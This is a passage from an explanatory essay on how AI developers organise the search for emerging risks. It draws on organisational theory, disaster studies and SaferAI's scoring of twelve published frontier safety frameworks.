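# How AI developers organise the search for emerging risks

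## What an emerging risk is and where in an AI company it can be noticed

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, employ people to find out what harm a model could do and to advise on whether to release it. These companies usually publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Much of the daily work under these policies starts from a list of known dangers. Developers have tried various teams, roles and procedures for noticing dangers that are not on the list.

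A listed risk is one that a company's rules already name and that the company already tests for. The usual example is help with biological weapons. Testers know what to ask the model, the company has decided how useful an answer must be to count as dangerous, and somebody is responsible for acting on the result. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote a list of this kind into the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names four risks that signatories must manage by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for further risks, using incidents,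 near misses and other evidence.

An emerging risk is a new or newly possible harm that no test, rule or owner in the organisation yet covers. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions one that grew out of the spread of "foundation models", large general models that other firms adapt for their own products. Suppose a bank, a hospital booking service and a tax adviser all build on the same model. A flaw in the model can then appear in all three products at the same time, and testing only the bank's product, however carefully, would not reveal this.

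Whether a risk is "emerging" depends on the organisation. The International Risk Governance Council's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) define emerging risks as new risks, or familiar ones under unfamiliar conditions, and add that a risk may be familiar to one manager and unknown to another. So a harm that academics have discussed for ten years can still be an emerging risk for a company where nobody tests for it. The guidelines also draw no sharp line between emerging and familiar risks, because an emerging risk gradually becomes familiar as people gather information and learn what works.

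### Ways of looking beyond the list

According to IRGC, organisations revise their list of risks after an accident or near miss, a visible change in their surroundings, or a deliberate attempt to look ahead. AI developers can use at least five methods, which differ a good deal in how far they go beyond what the company already knows.

Horizon scanning is the regular, organised search for early signs of change, including signs outside current priorities. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) divides it into five stages: deciding what to watch, choosing sources, following them, judging how much each sign matters, and reporting to people who can act. People doing this work mostly collect weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a problem that are too slight to trigger existing rules. A single odd item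 in noisy data rarely convinces anyone.

Scenario work means writing out how a harm could come about, including who does what with the model, which safeguards fail, and what happens next. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories develop scenarios for each risk after they have identified it. Scenarios developed in that order add detail about known risks but may not reveal new ones.

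Forecasting puts dates or probabilities on developments. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference of AI scientists, includes the study of usage data, the analysis of trends and the prediction of AI capabilities under forecasting. A forecaster needs a question to start from, so somebody must already have thought of the risk. IRGC also give a calculation that shows why a single predicted future deserves caution. If a path runs through five junctions and the forecaster picks a branch with a probability of 0.8 at each, the whole path has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it is roughly twice as likely to be wrong as right.

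In open-ended red teaming, testers probe a model for harms nobody has specified in advance, whereas ordinary testing checks for listed ones. Schuett recounts that OpenAI asked a group of outside experts to find ways of misusing its image generator DALL·E 2 before releasing it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a section on open-ended red teaming. It includes a part on integrating the findings, which is sensible because a surprising result is of little use if only the tester knows about it.

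Monitoring of deployed use tracks usage patterns, complaints, incidents and near misses after release. Its great advantage is that the users are real, but some harm may already have happened. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* notes that information about what led to a serious incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time anyone knows there was an incident. It concludes that companies should keep such records before any incident occurs.

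### Owners, advisers and auditors

Many industries divide work on risk according to the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, revised in July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The first line, the people who build and run a product, owns its risks. The second line, specialists in risk, law and compliance, advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal auditors, checks the work of both and reports to the board. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps this structure. He describes the second line as separate enough from the first to spot patterns or emerging risks, and the third as having no authority to make management decisions.

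In an AI company, Schuett would give ownership to the managers of individual products or the leaders of research projects, and above them to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The risk management and legal teams would be the advisers. The auditors could, among other things, check that the company complies with laws, standards and ethics principles, and do a more open-ended search for new risks.

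The model is unproven as a safeguard. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk in any industry, and in 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories seemed to have adopted it. Critics say that risk owners have incentives to favour profit, that advisers are too close to them and often lack the expertise to contradict them, and that several layers of responsibility can leave nobody feeling responsible. For studying AI companies, the model is mostly useful for asking whether a given team owns a risk, advises on it or audits it, though the answer is often unclear.

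A large AI developer typically has some version of the six bodies below, though names and boundaries vary. The release committee and the board committee are standing committees, meaning permanent groups that review models, launches or reports and advise or decide on them.

| Body | What it normally sees | Place in the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety team | Complaints, reports of abuse and usage statistics for products on the market | Owner, or adviser to the product's owner |
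| Catastrophic-risk evaluators | Test results for new models on listed risks of large-scale harm | Usually adviser |
| Policy team | Draft laws, public criticism, questions from governments | Usually adviser |
| Release committee | Summaries that other teams prepare before a launch | Owner, where it takes the decision |
| Board committee | Periodic reports from executives and auditors | Above all three lines |
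| Internal audit | Procedures, records and any mismatch between them | Auditor |

The product safety team knows what users do with the current model but may know little about the next one. Evaluators know more about the next model but may know little about how people use the current one. The release committee has the broadest responsibility within management, but it relies largely on what others choose to put in its papers. Internal audit could look across all of these groups, but Schuett wrote in 2022 that medium-sized laboratories usually had no such department. That gap motivated the proposal in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

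Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could act as advisers in the three-lines model, but that their members rarely think of risk management as their responsibility. He would generally avoid giving them the formal role. Yet they are probably the people most likely to run into something strange. A company can therefore have many staff who might notice a new danger but hardly anyone whose job description covers what to do next.

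Some companies add a foresight unit, a team that mainly studies possible future developments and their consequences. Whether such a unit helps depends on what the company does with its findings.

### From a weak signal to a changed rule

An emerging risk becomes a managed one in four steps: someone notices a weak signal, someone interprets it, someone takes responsibility for the risk, and a test or rule changes. The shared-model example shows how easily this process can fail. The case that follows is invented.

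The bank reports that its assistant has started to get dates wrong. An hour later the booking service reports the same thing. If the support staff treat both reports as user error and keep no record, nobody will investigate. Staff recognise an odd report more easily when somebody has already thought about what could go wrong. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically write down how people might misuse their systems. The review treats identifying risks as a separate stage, before analysis and mitigation.

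*Interpreting.* Two support agents have now each opened a ticket, and somebody has to compare them to see that they share a cause. Engineers could do their job well, finding the faulty update, repairing it within the hour and closing both tickets, and still miss the larger point that one mistake had reached a bank and a hospital at the same moment. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) says that, in general, risks affecting the whole enterprise become harder to detect when departments keep information to themselves. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% of organisations had not begun to integrate this work or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature effort. Wolters Kluwer sells software to auditors and the survey was not about AI companies, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

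*Finding an owner.* An analyst who writes a good memo about the shared dependence may have no obvious person to send it to, because one manager is responsible for the bank's product, another for the booking service, and neither for the connection between them. According to Schuett, such gaps can arise because nobody is responsible for the risk, as could happen with diffuse risks, because two teams each assume the other is dealing with it, or because the responsible person lacks the expertise, information or time. IRGC's remedy is a "conductor", who coordinates everyone involved in assessing, managing and communicating the risk and has the backing of top management.

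*Changing a test or rule.* The new owner might propose releasing updates to one sector at a time, to limit the damage from a faulty version. This would slow every release, and colleagues with deadlines may object. Companies sometimes get this far and stop. IRGC recounts that Kodak's engineers had developed digital photography as early as the 1970s and that people inside the company raised alerts. High profits from film left managers with little pressure to act, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012. The threat to Kodak was commercial, not a danger to the public, but the case shows that a company can have the relevant knowledge for decades without changing course.

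Not every signal should lead to a new rule. IRGC also accepts that the organisation may judge a risk tolerable, or that the risk may disappear. The number of signals that lead to new tests is therefore a poor measure of a foresight team. It seems better to ask whether someone who understood the signal considered it and recorded the reasons for their decision. Others can then revisit a dismissal when more evidence arrives.

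### Five questions to ask of any such body

The four steps can fail for different reasons in different companies. A team may have skilled forecasters but no way to get their findings to anyone in charge. A powerful committee may never hear about risks that aren't already on its agenda. Five questions help to identify where a company's process is weak.

1. What is the body's mandate? Miles and colleagues note that the purpose of a scanning exercise settles much of the rest, including its resources and its reporting line. People whose mandate is to test for listed risks can do it perfectly and find nothing new.

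2. Has it protected time? This means staff hours that the company reserves for anticipation and that managers cannot take for urgent work. Without them, a team may have a broad mandate on paper and spend the whole month on the next launch.

3. What models and data can it see? Access to unreleased models, usage records and incident reports makes different risks visible. One criticism of the three-lines model, which Schuett passes on, is that advisers may see only what the owners choose to show them, and may not realise it.

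4. What decision rights has it? Decision rights are the formal power to block, delay or change a release or a training run, the process that produces a model. Their absence is not always a defect. Internal auditors lack them by design, because an auditor who took management decisions would later have to audit those same decisions.

5. To whom does it report? A team that reports to the head of a product needs that person's goodwill to pass on bad news about the product. Board members have the opposite difficulty. The non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, which is why Schuett wants internal audit to have its own direct line to the board. There is also the matter of speed: a quarterly report is a poor vehicle for something that somebody noticed this morning, and Miles and colleagues raise the option of a separate channel for urgent findings.

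## Why committees and safety teams attend to present problems

A release committee made up of thoughtful people can still spend every meeting on this month's launch. Researchers have studied similar behaviour since the 1950s, mostly in factories, product development and the files of disaster inquiries. Their explanations include a shortage of time, the agendas and reports that determine what a committee hears about, and the limits of what people can imagine. These can all hold at once, but the remedies differ. More staff hours would help a team that is short of time, but a team that cannot imagine the danger might spend those hours on the tests it already runs.

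### Routine work and deadlines

James March and Herbert Simon gave one of the earliest explanations in their book *Organizations* (1958). They called it "Gresham's law of planning", after the economic principle that bad money drives good money out of circulation. In their version, routine drives out planning. People tend to do tasks with a known procedure first, even when they are not especially short of time. For example, a safety analyst who owes a customer an answer by Friday will write that answer before a memo about the dangers of a model that does not exist yet, because nobody is waiting for the memo.

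In a later text, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, Simon adds crises to the everyday pressures that push planning aside. He also thinks a major purpose of planning is to save scarce attention for what matters. If he is right, daily pressure displaces the work that would help managers decide what to drop.

Zhu, Yang and Hsee tested a related tendency in *The Mere Urgency Effect* (2018). In five experiments, people chose between two tasks, one of which paid less but seemed about to expire. They were more likely to choose the worse-paid task when it seemed urgent, even when the researchers controlled for good reasons to do it first, such as the task being easier, its reward being more certain, or a plan to do the other task afterwards. This suggests that a deadline can attract people even when it is no guide to what is worth doing. The participants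 were individuals choosing between small tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a committee with a written mandate.

### Returns that are nearer and surer

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, which is using and refining what an organisation already knows, from exploration, which is searching for something new. The returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive, and often arrive in a different part of the organisation.

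An evaluator could either improve the company's test of whether its models help with biological weapons or spend a month looking for harms that have no test. Colleagues can use the better test at the next launch. The month of looking may produce nothing, or it may produce a finding that helps a different team two years later. An organisation that learns from experience will come to prefer work on the test, and each choice may look sensible. Practice also makes people better at testing, which makes testing still more rewarding. March argues that this process works well in the short run but can be self-destructive in the long run, because an organisation may become so good at an inferior activity that it never gains experience with a better one.

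March also simulated how an organisation learns. The organisation has 50 members and an official set of beliefs, the "code", about 30 features of the world. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code is updated to reflect the views of members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false. March ran the simulation 80 times with each combination of learning speeds. The organisation's final beliefs were most accurate when the code was updated quickly and members adopted it slowly, because the code can improve only while some members still disagree with it.

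If something like this holds in AI companies, new safety researchers who very quickly learn to think in terms of the company's list of risks may stop mentioning risks it leaves out. But this is an analogy from a simulation with invented facts, and real newcomers can also be wrong about what the list is missing.

### The capability trap

March explains why an organisation might gradually stop looking ahead, and Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why it might then be unable to start again. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* draws on more than a dozen of their case studies in industries such as telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals and cars.

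A manager whose group is falling short can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve how they work. Overtime helps immediately but only while it lasts, whereas improvement lasts longer but may take several years to show in a complicated process such as product development. When people can't work any more hours, they start taking time from maintenance, training and improvement. Output goes up because machines usually keep running for a while without maintenance. Later they break down more often, the group falls short again, and the manager asks for still more effort. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

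Managers caught in the trap have trouble recognising it. In one of the article's illustrations, they demand extra output worth six hours of work per person per week. Workers find two of those hours by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting training and improvement. The managers see the full six hours' worth of output and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate the working time gained through pressure by a factor of three. Staff may add to the misperception by hiding problems. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects in the hope that someone else's would be discovered first.

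If a safety team skips its search for new risks for one quarter, the launch stays on schedule and probably nothing terrible happens. If an unforeseen harm appears a year later, few people will connect it with the skipped search.

*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) turned the argument into a computer model of a firm that works on this year's and next year's products at the same time. When this year's product runs into trouble, staff leave the early work on next year's product, which then has more faults when its turn comes. In the simulation, the firm recovered from a one-off 20% increase in workload but never recovered from a 25% increase, even though the workload returned to normal, so the tipping point lay between the two.

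A smaller example shows where such a tipping point comes from. The team and all its numbers are invented.

The team has 100 working hours a quarter, and fixed work, such as required tests, takes 40 of them. Ten new risks arise each quarter, and catching one early takes 5 hours, so catching them all would take 50 of the remaining 60 hours. For each risk it misses, the team must spend 8 hours on repairs in the next quarter. The team always does fixed work and repairs first because they are urgent, and spends whatever time is left on catching new risks early.

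Suppose an incident raises urgent work to 60 hours in one quarter. The team has 40 hours left, catches eight risks and misses two. Those two add 16 hours of urgent work in the next quarter, bringing the total to 56. The team then misses 1.2 risks on average, and in the following quarter it again has the 50 hours it needs.

Now suppose the incident raises urgent work to 75 hours. The team catches only five risks, and the five it misses add 40 hours of repairs in the next quarter. Urgent work rises to 80 hours, then 88, then about 101, which leaves no time for anticipation. From then on the team misses all ten risks every quarter. Their repairs take 80 hours, so with the fixed work the team has 120 hours of urgent work and 100 hours to do it in, long after the original incident has ended.

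| Quarter | Urgent work rises to 60 hours | Urgent work rises to 75 hours | Rise to 75, with 50 hours reserved for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 urgent, 40 left | 75 urgent, 25 left | 75 urgent, 50 reserved |
| 2 | 56 urgent, 44 left | 80 urgent, 20 left | 65 urgent, 50 reserved |
| 3 | 50 urgent, 50 left | 88 urgent, 12 left | 55 urgent, 50 reserved |
| 4 | 40 urgent, 60 left | 101 urgent, none left | 45 urgent, 50 reserved |
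| 5 | 40 urgent, 60 left | 120 urgent, none left | 40 urgent, 50 reserved |

To find the tipping point, let *u* be the urgent hours in one quarter. When *u* is between 50 and 100, the team catches (100 − *u*)/5 risks and misses the rest. Urgent hours in the next quarter are therefore

40 + 8 × (10 − (100 − *u*)/5) = 1.6*u* − 40.

The load stays constant if *u* = 1.6*u* − 40, which gives *u* ≈ 67. Below 67 hours the load shrinks each quarter, and above 67 it grows. The factor of 1.6 is the 8 staff hours a late repair takes divided by the 5 an early catch takes. If late repairs took less time than early catches, there would be no trap, and the team would save staff hours by waiting.

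The tipping point also depends on how busy the team is in normal times. If fixed work took 45 hours instead of 40, the tipping point would fall to about 58 hours, and the team could no longer absorb the shock to 60 hours. Repenning and colleagues also found in their model that the fuller the normal schedule, the smaller the shock that can tip the firm over.

The team recovers from the larger shock when it reserves 50 hours for anticipation, as the last column of the table shows. In the first quarter it has only 50 hours for 75 hours of urgent work, so 25 hours of that work must wait. But it catches all ten risks and creates no new repairs. The backlog falls to 15 hours in the second quarter and 5 in the third, and disappears in the fourth.

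This works only if urgent work can wait. If postponed work grew by more than 40% a quarter, say because angry customers kept writing back, the initial backlog of 25 hours would grow instead of shrinking. Some work cannot wait at all, such as stopping a model that is leaking private data, so the reserve needs an exception for emergencies, and those emergencies could easily use up the reserved time. Starting early also helps. A team that already faces 120 urgent hours a quarter would need eight quarters with the reserve in place to clear its backlog, and someone would have to defend two years of late work.

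Repenning and colleagues recommend keeping some staff time unassigned. General advice to take on fewer projects rarely had much effect in the organisations they knew, so they favour strict rules. They also warn against bringing new tools and procedures into a group that is already overloaded, because learning them takes time. On this view, an AI company could make matters worse by giving a busy safety team a new horizon-scanning procedure without removing any of its existing work.

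It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI developers' committees and safety teams. The capability-trap theory grew out of two improvement initiatives at one carmaker. Repenning and Sterman's *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors* likewise studied two processes at one firm. Both articles from 2001 add cases from other industries, but neither measured a tipping point in a team that looks for unknown harms. The cost of catching a problem early may also be much harder to estimate for such a team than for a production line.

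### Agendas and reports

A committee with plenty of time could still never hear about an emerging risk. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that what decision-makers do depends on which issues and possible answers they focus on. He argues that their focus depends on their situation, which the firm largely creates through its meetings, reports and procedures. He expects the situation to explain what people attend to better than their personal characteristics do.

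One of his examples is a committee meeting, where the location, length, documents, agenda and voting rules all affect which matters come to mind. Members who meet at a factory are likely to think about production, and firms often hold meetings away from the office when they want new ideas. The agenda and the meeting's length also affect how much time people spend on each item.

Suppose a member of a release committee worries that lonely people are relying on chatbots for company. The agenda lists three launches, and the committee can approve each one, delay it or ask for more tests. The worry is not about any particular launch, so none of these decisions addresses it. The member might raise it under "any other business", when little time remains. A standing agenda item might help if someone were assigned to prepare it, but replacing the members with more far-sighted people would do little.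 The committee also needs an agreed way to weigh impressions that no test score supports. OpenAI faced this difficulty with its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Ocasio based his theory on earlier research, including field experiments by Robert Cialdini and colleagues on littering in public parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places, and even less when they saw a single piece of litter, probably because it reminded them of the rule. Bower's study of investment decisions in a large American firm is closer to the subject. Managers at different stages of the process defined the situation differently and paid attention to different issues. Neither study involved a committee that reviews technology for unknown dangers.

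### Warnings before a disaster

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined public inquiries into three major disasters to find out what people had failed to notice beforehand. In each case he found an "incubation" stage, in which events that contradicted accepted beliefs about danger accumulated unnoticed until something set off the disaster.

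One case was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966. A post on the American Geophysical Union's blog site (AGU, 2016) notes that the tribunal's report has almost 100 pages on earlier slides of this kind, including one in 1939 about five miles away. The information was available, but the National Coal Board did not recognise that such slides were a serious threat.

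Another case was the collision at Hixon in England, where a train hit a long, slow road transporter on a level crossing. The haulage company had worried that electricity might arc from the overhead wire to the load, and while it concentrated on that danger it did not consider that a train might arrive before the transporter had cleared the track. Turner calls a problem that draws attention away from another danger in this way a decoy. A listed risk could conceivably have the same effect in an AI company. Staff who have worked hard on the danger that everyone talks about may feel that they have dealt with danger in general.

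In two of Turner's cases, outsiders had foreseen that an accident was possible, and the organisations disregarded them. He later wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they consider necessary. For an AI developer, the outsiders might be users, journalists or academics, whose complaints may go no further than the public relations department.

Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* repeats Andrew Hopkins's summary of why, according to Turner, organisations fail to use warnings. The information may be completely unknown, or people may notice it without appreciating it. Perhaps nobody puts the pieces together, or staff keep bad news from senior managers. Finally, the information may not fit any existing category. This last reason is especially awkward for a company that works from a list of risks. An employee who reports a new kind of incident on a form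 with eight categories will probably choose the closest one, and the people who count incidents each month will see nothing unusual.

Turner's cases show how a warning can go astray, but they don't show how many of the odd reports a safety team receives deserve attention. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective article on his work, quotes his warning against judging decision-makers harshly with the benefit of hindsight. It also quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who objected that accident investigations examine only systems that failed. Other organisations may have ignored similar warnings for years without a disaster, so there was no inquiry into them.

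### Failures of imagination

In the invented example, a team that spends 50 hours on anticipation catches all ten risks, but real teams have no such guarantee. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, looked at what happened when AI researchers had to think about harm. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had asked everyone submitting a paper in 2020 to include a statement on the paper's possible social impact. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the papers, which were already available as drafts.

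They found several worrying habits. Some researchers considered harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster. Some expected bad intentions from users but not from developers, or left ethical responsibility to whoever applied the work later. One team was confident that a failure of its method might confuse engineers but would have no ethical or social consequences. Other researchers did better by considering several groups of people, admitting what they could not foresee, or discussing the risks of their own safety measures.

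The term "failure of imagination" comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, and here it means picturing the future too poorly to capture what actually happens. Boyarskaya and colleagues think that checklists can make this worse. A checklist has to be general, so it often misses differences between technologies and between the people they affect. Its users may also learn from it which harms count. As an example of a harm that a list could easily miss, they cite software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built such software for product reviews, and others later used it to predict whether someone was suicidal. A tester with a checklist for product reviews would have had no reason to consider that use.

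The researchers suggest asking who the system could affect, including people who never use it; how much control those people have; and what others could do with the output. They also want affected people and outside experts to take part. These proposals are plausible, but the study did not test whether they help anyone find more harms. Its sample was small, and writing a paragraph for a conference is different from reviewing a product for a living. Still, the study is direct evidence about people who build AI, and it suggests that asking them to think about the future does not by itself produce much foresight.

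### Reports from inside technology companies

Interviews with responsible-AI staff, whose job is to make AI products fair, safe and accountable, come closest to showing how these pressures work inside companies. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues interviewed practitioners at companies that develop or use AI. Interviewees commonly said their companies tended to act in response to outside pressure, such as damaging press coverage, and much less often because of a routine search for problems.

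*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies centred on product launches. Their work was hard to express in the metrics their companies used to set goals and give rewards. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from knowledge and colleagues they had relied on. People who raised ethical problems often took considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

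These accounts fit the theories fairly well. Launches displaced slower work, as March and Simon would expect, and work without a clear measure of success did badly, as March would expect. But interviews cannot show how much each pressure contributed, and staff may blame the organisation for failures that had other causes. Both studies also describe responsible-AI staff of several years ago, whose work differed from that of people who test autonomous agents today. A more recent review by Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically write down possible misuse, but this is compatible with almost every explanation and so does not help to choose between them.

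| Explanation | Where it comes from | Support in these studies from people who work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and deadlines displace planning | Organisation theory and experiments with individuals | Interviewees describe the pressure of launches; nobody measured its effect |
| Exploration pays later and less surely | Theory and simulation | Interviewees describe trouble with work that is hard to quantify |
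| Overload leads to a capability trap | Case studies in other industries and simulation | None |
| Agendas and reports steer attention | Theory and earlier studies outside AI | None |
| Warnings accumulate unnoticed | Inquiries into three disasters | None |
| People fail to imagine the harm | Impact statements by AI researchers | Direct but small, and about research papers |

### The case for present problems

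Committees may also attend to present problems because they ought to. A present harm usually has victims, and a company that knows about them has an obvious duty to help. Staff can examine what happened, try a remedy and see whether the complaints stop. The company may also have legal duties, and a release committee that put off fixing a known privacy fault to discuss possible risks in 2030 would struggle to justify the delay to a regulator or to the people whose data had leaked.

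Forecasts of harm are much harder to check. If a team warns of a danger, the company takes precautions and nothing happens, the warning may have been excellent or worthless. Repenning and Sterman took their title from an engineer's complaint that nobody gets credit for preventing a problem. The same uncertainty makes it hard to fault people who prevent nothing. Even a careful forecast becomes unreliable after a few uncertain steps, as IRGC's calculation with five junctions shows. March warns that an organisation that explores too much ends up with many undeveloped ideas and too little competence in anything.

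False alarms can make catching risks early take more staff time than repairing the harm later. Suppose only half of the risks that the hypothetical team investigates are real. The team then spends 10 hours for each real risk it catches early, compared with 8 hours to repair the harm from one it misses.

But the 8 hours cover only the time a missed risk takes from the team, not the harm to everyone else. Saving two staff hours is a poor reason to wait if missing a risk means that a chatbot gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice. Waiting may well be right for minor faults that are easy to reverse. The case for looking ahead is therefore strongest where the harm would be severe or hard to undo, and a company can set priorities on that basis without claiming to know exactly what will happen.

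Timing is also a problem. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge, who held that nobody can predict the social consequences of a technology early in its life, which supports the sceptics. But he added that by the time the need for change is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. A company that waits for good evidence may find that customers have built their businesses around the feature it now wants to remove. Some cheap precautions, such as keeping usage records or releasing a feature to a small group first, make sense before the evidence is good because they leave the company able to change course later.

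Looking beyond the list can also mean finding harms that already exist. Boyarskaya and colleagues found that researchers often overlooked harm to disadvantaged groups. People in these groups may be suffering from a product but not know of a complaint form, or find no category that fits their case. For the company this is an emerging risk, even though the harm is already happening and evidence of it exists.

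A team can make its forecasts easier to check by writing down what it expects to see, by when, and what would change its mind. This won't show whether a disaster that never came was prevented or was never going to happen, but it will reveal when people keep pushing back a warning's deadline. How many hours to reserve for early warnings depends on the share that turn out to be real and the total harm from acting late, and none of these studies measured either in an AI company. A team could start collecting rough figures by recording how long it spent on each early warning and what became of it.

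## What twelve written safety frameworks say about risks not yet listed

An AI company that set aside staff time to look for risks not on its list would probably say so in its safety framework. Twelve companies have published frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and found almost no commitments to search for unknown risks.

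### How the scores work

The assessors scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all. The criteria came from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, who had adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% if its framework contained nothing on the subject, 10% for a bare mention, and 50% for a decent description with important gaps. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

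The total is a weighted average. For example, in the score for finding unknown risks before release, the company's own search counts for 70% and a search by outsiders counts for 30%. NVIDIA got 10% for its own search and 0% for the outside search, so its combined score was 7%.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These totals depend little on how companies look for emerging risks. Under the published weights, finding unknown risks before release counts for 5% of the total, and monitoring for them after release for another 1.25%. A company could ignore both and still score almost 94%. Anthropic had the highest total despite scoring 0% on both.

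The scores also measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because Anthropic did not promise it in its framework and the practice might have ended. Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company that keeps its promise may still do the work badly, and the assessors did not try to judge quality.

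There are two further reasons for caution. The assessors disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Several assessors, including Campos, also co-wrote the proposal that supplied the criteria. They describe the criteria as aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. These problems matter less for the results on unknown risks, because seeing that a document contains nothing on a subject takes less judgement than deciding whether a description deserves 25% or 50%.

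### Searching before and after release

To score well on searching for unknown risks before release, a company had to promise to look for new kinds of harm, or new ways a model could cause a known one. It also had to explain who would search, and what expertise, time and access they would have. Nine companies scored 0%. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA each scored 7%. Amazon and G42 had indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA had written that it might test for "emerging risks".

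The results were slightly better for the period after release, when a company can learn from real use. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for having an internal process to identify new risk domains (new categories of harm). The table shows these scores, the overall scores and four related criteria.

| Company | Overall | Finding unknown risks before release | Finding new risks after release | Adding new risks to the company's risk models | Central risk function | Internal audit |
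|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
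| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A "risk model" in the table is a step-by-step account of how a danger could lead to harm. Different companies scored highest on different measures. Meta described how it would find new risks and add them to its assessments, but described no central risk team or internal audit. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit but promised very little searching for new risks, so its auditors would have little of that work to examine.

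Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% for governance, but only 10% for finding unknown risks before release. None of the twelve frameworks had anything better on that criterion, so a company that wants to promise such a search must find a model elsewhere.

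A company that wants to look for unlisted risks can draw on published methods for open-ended red teaming and on an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, which promised a team effort to add new categories of risk as they appeared. But the methods are far from settled. Ziosi and colleagues note that ways of anticipating misuse remain immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on the user's instructions and on the tools and software around them. Researchers have also produced a growing number of systematic lists of AI harms, so a company writing a framework can borrow a list more easily than a procedure for finding risks the list leaves out.

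Some companies have also become vaguer about where new evidence would come from. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed evidence it would use when monitoring a released model, including incidents of misuse, further test results and updated accounts of possible threats. In version 3.0 it mentioned only "post-market monitoring". The company may well have kept the same practices, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework whether anyone reads the misuse reports.

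### Meta's workshops

Meta had the most developed procedure for adding new risks. In the framework that SaferAI scored, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, then worked out how someone could use a model to cause them. One such outcome was an automated break-in to a large company's well-protected computer network. Meta described what an attacker would have to do, which abilities the model would need, and how to test for them.

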